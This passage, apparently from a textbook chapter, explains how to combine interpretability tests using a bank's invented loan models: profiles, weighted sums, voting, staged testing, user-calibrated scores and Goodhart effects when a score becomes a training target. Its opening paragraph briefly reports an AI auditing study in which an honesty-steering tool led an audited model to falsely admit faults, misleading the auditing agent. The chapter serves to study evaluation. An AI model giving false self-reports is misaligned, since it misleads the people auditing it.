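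Misleading evidence hurt the auditor's performance more than unused evidence did. One tool altered the audited model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered model's answers often included admissions of faults it didn't have. The auditor followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with conversation alone.

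## Combining the tests

The bank's tests give different results for which of its four invented models is easiest to understand. On the generic questions, the prototype model ranks level with the small tree or above it, but the loan officers did better with the small tree. The counts are comparable only between the two trees. The bank has to use these results together to choose one model.

### Why use more than one test

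Heuristic counts can only compare models of the same type, while generic questions can compare different types, such as a tree and a support vector machine (SVM). User tests can do both, but they are too expensive to repeat for every candidate model.

The tests also go wrong for different reasons. A count doesn't reflect what the features mean. A generic grade can reflect abilities that the finished model may not use. A user test can mislead through chance or because the participants don't resemble the real users. If the errors are unrelated, agreement between tests is strong evidence. Suppose two tests each pick the more understandable of two models 80% of the time. Both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 64/68 = 94% of the time.

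Agreement between two tests adds much less evidence if they share a flaw. Suppose that the same flaw misleads both tests in 15% of cases, and that each test is still right 80% of the time overall. When they agree, they are right only 83% of the time, which is hardly better than using one test. In the bank's example, the small tree beats the large one on depth, leaves, nodes and conditions, but these four results provide little more evidence than one, because they all measure size.

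Tests of different kinds can also share a flaw. The tree that splits only on whether the SVM's stored score is positive has 3 nodes, gets 2 points out of 3 on the generic questions, and would be trivial for officers to predict once they saw the score. It would do well on all three kinds of test, although it only repeats the SVM's decisions, because none of the tests checks where a feature comes from. An *explain* question would expose the problem, because an officer could only tell a refused applicant to get a higher score.

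### Reporting every measure side by side

The simplest way to combine tests is a profile, which lists the results without adding them up.

| Measure (invented figures) | SVM | Large tree | Prototype model | Small tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 400 cases | 48 | 56 | 60 | 64 |
| Interpretability index | – | 24 | – | 8 |
| Selects features? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Typical cases? | no | no | yes | no |
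| Boundary directly encoded? | yes | yes | disputed | yes |
| Correct forward predictions | 55% | 80% | 84% | 92% |

From left to right, the models make more errors and become easier to predict, so no model is both the most accurate and the easiest to predict. The bank still has to choose, but it can use the profile to compare what it would gain and lose with each model. For example, moving from the small tree to the large one avoids 8 errors in 400 cases but lowers the officers' score by 12 points.

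A profile gives no information about models left out of it. For example, a tree that splits only on steady income would match the prototype model's forecasts, be smaller and make fewer errors than the small tree, and surely be no harder to use.

Readers of a profile also have to decide for themselves how much weight to give each row, and the way the profile is drawn can influence them. Backhaus and Seiffert plotted accuracy, model size and interpretability on the three axes of a radar plot, where each model appears as a triangle. Doubling all three scores quadruples the triangle's area, so anyone who compares areas will overestimate the difference.

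Lisboa, Saralajew and colleagues (2023), in *The coming of age of interpretable and explainable machine learning models*, propose a much longer profile with three main headings:

- *Correctness* has five parts. Sensitivity requires, among other things, that a feature which never affects the predictions gets no importance. Stability means that similar cases get similar explanations. Fidelity means that one can rebuild the prediction from the explanation. Diversity means that the explanation uses concepts that don't overlap. Continuity means that, near any given case, the prediction can't change much unless the explanation does.
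- *Completeness* records whether an explanation covers the whole range of inputs or only part of it.
- *Comprehensibility* covers grounding (whether the explanation uses class-typical representations that people understand), compactness, and efficiency (how readily people can use it).

They fill in this profile for twelve classes of method from their own experience, assuming the best case for each class. They claim that only prototype methods and generalized additive models (which add up separate curves for one or two features at a time) satisfy all the quantitative properties.

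The article's own table doesn't support this, because it has a dash for additive models under efficiency and one for prototype methods under diversity. The second dash may be a slip, because the article's definition of diversity gives the example of prototypes that each have their own, non-overlapping region of the data. The claim about additive models would hold if efficiency were not a quantitative property, but the article lists efficiency among the criteria it calls "amenable to measurement".

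The row for decision trees has a different problem. Trees get no credit for compactness because their depth "can be excessively large". That is a tree's worst case rather than its best, so the bank's 7-node tree gets the same dash as a tree with a billion nodes.

A finished model can also do worse on these tests than its class does. Prototype methods as a class pass the sensitivity test, but the bank's prototype model gives a weight of 0.3 to large debts, even though they never change its forecast. If officers treat the weights as the explanation, the model fails that test. The headings are a useful checklist, but the tester should check the actual model against each one.

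### Margot and Luta's weighted sum

A weighted sum gives a single ranking. Margot and Luta define the interpretability of a rule-learning algorithm as

α₁ × predictivity + α₂ × stability + α₃ × simplicity

where the analyst chooses the weights, which must add up to 1. Each part normally lies between 0 and 1.

Predictivity is 1 minus the model's error divided by the error of a simple baseline. For the bank, the baseline is always guessing "will repay", which makes 160 errors. The small tree therefore scores 1 − 64/160 = 0.60 and the large one 1 − 56/160 = 0.65. (Margot and Luta measure error on cases kept out of training, so the bank's figures are a little generous.)

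To measure stability, the tester splits the training data at random into two halves, learns a set of rules from each, and calculates the Dice-Sørensen index:

2 × (number of rules in both sets) / (rules in the first set + rules in the second)

Suppose the two small trees have 4 rules each and share 3, which gives 6/8 = 0.75, and the two large trees have 8 rules each and share 2, which gives 4/16 = 0.25. For numerical features, Margot and Luta first group thresholds into bins, because two samples would almost never produce exactly the same threshold. Simplicity, calculated from the interpretability index as before, is 1 for the small tree and 0.33 for the large one.

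With equal weights on predictivity, stability and simplicity, the small tree scores 0.78 and the large one 0.41. If stability and simplicity keep equal weights, the large tree scores higher only when predictivity has more than 92% of the total weight.

It is less clear what the sum measures. Stability is a property of the learning algorithm, and an officer who reads one tree can't see whether another sample would have produced a different one. Stability matters if the bank retrains its model every year and the officers have to learn new rules each time. The index also compares only the form of the rules. If two features always have the same value, swapping one for the other in a rule doesn't change which people it covers, but the index treats the two versions as different.

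The bank can't use the sum to compare all four of its models. The SVM has a predictivity of 0.70 and the prototype model 0.63, but neither has rules, so their stability and simplicity are undefined.

### Failures that a sum conceals

When Margot and Luta compared five algorithms for predicting students' final grades, the rule-learning algorithm SIRUS had the highest combined score, 0.63, because its stability and simplicity were both 1. Its predictivity was 0.24, meaning that its squared error was only 24% lower than that of always guessing the average grade. None of the other four algorithms predicted the grades much better, but the combined scores don't show this.

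An even worse model can win. Suppose the bank adds two trees with one question each. The first uses steady income and makes 60 errors. The second uses the phone contract and predicts "will repay" whatever the answer. Each tree gets the same rules from both samples, so its stability is 1.

| Tree (invented figures) | Predictivity | Stability | Simplicity | Equal-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
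| Steady income only | 0.63 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Phone contract, always "will repay" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Small tree | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Large tree | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The income tree deserves to come first. But the phone-contract tree, which predicts nothing, beats the small tree by a wide margin.

The small tree's score has fallen from 0.78 to 0.53 because simplicity depends on which other models are in the comparison. This dependence can reverse the ranking of two models that haven't changed. If the large tree had been perfectly stable, it would have scored 0.66 against the small tree's 0.78 before the income tree was added, and 0.58 against the small tree's 0.53 afterwards. Margot and Luta say that their score makes sense only within a given set of algorithms, but a tester who picks the set can influence which model scores highest.

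Multiplying the three parts would prevent both problems. The phone-contract tree would get 0, because its predictivity is 0 and a zero in any part makes the product 0. Adding a simpler model would divide every simplicity score by the same number, so the other models would stay in the same order. The drawback is that a clear and accurate tree would also get 0 if its two samples happened to share no rules.

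### One judgement can reverse the order

Other sums give a less stable ranking than this one. Suppose the bank averages the generic grade, as a fraction of 3, with the officers' share of correct forward predictions. The small tree gets (0.67 + 0.92)/2 = 0.79. The prototype model gets (1 + 0.84)/2 = 0.92 if its grade is 3, but only (0.67 + 0.84)/2 = 0.75 if its grade is 2. The winner therefore depends on whether "directly encoded" requires a model to store its boundary explicitly, which a reader could not tell from the final scores alone.

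The weights matter as well. With a grade of 3, the prototype model wins whenever

w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.84 > w × 0.67 + (1 − w) × 0.92

where w is the weight on the generic grade. This is true for any w above 0.19. With a grade of 2, the small tree wins at every weight below 1.

The choice of scale also implicitly weights the tests. Officers can get 50% of forward predictions right by guessing, so the bank might reasonably rescale the results to make 50% count as 0. The small tree's 92% then becomes 0.84, the prototype model's 84% becomes 0.68, and the threshold for w rises from 0.19 to 0.32.

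These difficulties also arise outside machine learning. Saisana and Tarantola (2002), who write about composite indicators in general, adopt a definition in which the parts have no common meaningful unit and there is "no obvious way of weighting" them.

Voting is an alternative that needs no common scale. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) criticises benchmarks that rank systems by their average score, and proposes rules from social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. In the simplest version, each measure votes for the model that does better on it. With errors, generic grade and forward prediction as the three voters, the prototype model beats the small tree by two votes to one if its grade is 3, and ties with it if its grade is 2. The disputed grade can still decide between a win and a tie, but it can no longer reverse the ranking. However, the prototype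 model's lead of 4 errors in 400 counts for as much as the small tree's lead of 8 points with the officers, which is hard to defend.

### Testing in stages

The bank can also run the tests one after another, starting with the cheapest. It could discard any model with a generic grade below 2, keep only the smallest model of each type, and have its officers test the rest. The first stage would remove the SVM and the second would remove the large tree, leaving the small tree and the prototype model.

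Staging solves some of the earlier problems. The prototype model passes whether its grade is 2 or 3. The user test needs 80 officers instead of 160. It also involves only one comparison, so the small tree's lead of 8 points needs no correction for multiple comparisons and is significant. If the bank used all 160 officers on the two remaining models, the standard error would fall from 3.1 points to 2.2.

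An early test may remove a good model, and no later test can bring it back. Here the bank discards its two most accurate models before any officer has seen them. One safeguard is to include one of the discarded models in the user test anyway. If officers do well with it, the earlier stages were too strict.

The order of the stages can change which model is chosen. Bibal and Frénay, following an idea of Weihs and Sondhauss, suggest first choosing the representation that a group of users understands best, and then the most accurate model that can be shown that way. If the bank's officers do best with tables, as the beginners in Huysmans and colleagues' experiment did, the bank will start with the 16-row table. All four models can be written as such a table, so the bank will choose the SVM, which makes the fewest errors. In the other order, the SVM was eliminated first. Both procedures are reasonable,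 but the table lets officers look up any forecast, while the generic test was meant to find models whose parts help people learn something about borrowers.

Subhash and colleagues also see computed properties as a way to pick out promising methods before more expensive user studies, but only if the tester knows which properties the task requires. An explanation that tells refused applicants what to change should not list changes that make no difference, though a scientist looking for new ideas may not mind such false leads. The bank's prototype model passed the generic test, but it would fail a test designed for refused applicants, because its weight on debts suggests that paying them off would help.

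### Fitting the measures to what users say and do

In their survey, Bibal and Frénay called on researchers to link the results of user studies with heuristics, so that algorithms could optimise the interpretability that users describe. This calibration replaces weights a tester would otherwise have to make up with weights estimated from users' answers.

They tried it on two-dimensional pictures of complex data. In an experiment described by Bibal and Frénay (2016), in *Learning Interpretability for Visualizations using Adapted Cox Models through a User Experiment*, 40 first-year students compared pairs of pictures in which a computer had arranged handwritten digits. They chose the picture for which they better understood how the computer had positioned the digits. The researchers then gave each picture a score s, a weighted sum of several quality measures, and fitted the weights so that

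probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

came as close as possible to the students' choices. To test the result, they repeatedly fitted the weights on two-thirds of the students and predicted the choices of the rest.

| Measure | Agreement with students' choices |
|---|---|
| Number of classes in the picture | 63.6% |
| Best measure of how well the classes separate | 68.5% |
| How well the picture preserves neighbours in the original data | 71.5% |
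| Fitted combination | 76.4% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The combination beat the best single measure in 99.3% of the repetitions, so the gain of about 5 points is reliable, though modest. In interviews, students confirmed that they looked for clearly separated groups. But the single measure that best predicted their choices compared the picture with the original data, which they couldn't see, so asking users what matters to them is not a safe way to choose the weights. Some of their choices had little to do with any measure. For example, two students said that, when they had no other preference, they chose one picture because it looked like a clock.

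*DumbleDR* (2021) combined measures of plots of high-dimensional data and predicted with 78% accuracy which plots people liked or found misleading. But a combination that fits one dataset well may fit another less well. In *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012), a combination of automated measures explained 91% of the variation in people's responses on one dataset and only 57% on another.

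Judgements like these measure how understandable something seems. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, used questions with right answers instead. Their 334 respondents saw mathematical formulas and had to work out the output for a given input, or say how a formula behaved as one variable changed. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence and fitted this estimate, in percent:

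79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × compositions

Size is the total number of variables, constants and operations in a formula, counting repeats. Compositions are non-arithmetic operations applied directly to one another, as in the sine of a cosine. Adding "+ x" to a formula adds two symbols, one of them an operation, and lowers the estimate by 0.9. Taking the sine of something lowers it by at least 4.1, although it adds only one symbol and would be the smaller change under a plain count. The fitted estimate draws on more information than a plain count, but it explained only about half of the variation in formulas left out of the fit.

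The bank could use the same method to choose its penalty for each extra leaf. Suppose a study of many trees found that each leaf lowers the officers' forward-prediction score by 3 points. The large tree has four more leaves than the small one and makes 8 fewer errors in 400 cases, or 2 fewer per extra leaf. The bank would have to decide whether losing 3 points matters more than avoiding 2 errors. Calibration can't make that decision, but it lets a bank manager choose the penalty by weighing measured effects rather than arbitrarily.

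### When the score becomes a training target

A score that describes finished models fairly well can fail once an algorithm maximises it, because the algorithm selects whatever raises the score, whether or not it makes the model more interpretable. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a score can rise sharply without any improvement in what it is supposed to measure. The paper examines two popular scores for how faithfully an explanation highlights the words behind a model's prediction. The two scores can't add up to more than 1. On film reviews, the researchers raised the average total from 0.14 to 0.78 without changing the predictions or the highlighted words. After this treatment, even randomly chosen words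 scored higher than the ordinary highlighting methods did without it.

The bank's combined score has a similar weakness. If its algorithm can use the SVM's stored output as a feature, a tree that tests only this feature has a predictivity of 0.70 and a simplicity of 1. If both samples also produce the same rules, the tree scores 0.90, more than any tree in the table above. An algorithm that maximised the score would choose this tree, and the bank would end up relying on the SVM despite the high interpretability score.

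Calibrated scores can also fail, because training may produce models unlike those in the user study. Virgolin and colleagues used their estimate as a goal for an algorithm that evolves formulas, and compared the results with those from the usual goal of keeping formulas short. At the same point on the trade-off between error and interpretability, the new formulas were usually at least as accurate. They were often longer, but contained fewer operations such as sines. The researchers judged by eye that they were at least as easy to interpret, which is plausible, but didn't run a second survey to check. The algorithm could also use exponentials and logarithms, which the estimate penalized in the same way as sines even though the survey hadn't included them.

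One remedy is to update the estimate of interpretability from the user's feedback during training, as *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (2021) does. The user judges the models that the algorithm finds, so the estimate can change when those models start to score well without being interpretable.

The bank can also keep one test out of training, just as it should keep some loans out to count errors. If the algorithm minimises the index, officers could answer *explain* questions about the finished tree as the final check, which should not be another count of conditions. If they do worse than they did with earlier trees that had a higher index, the algorithm has probably lowered the index without making the tree easier to understand.
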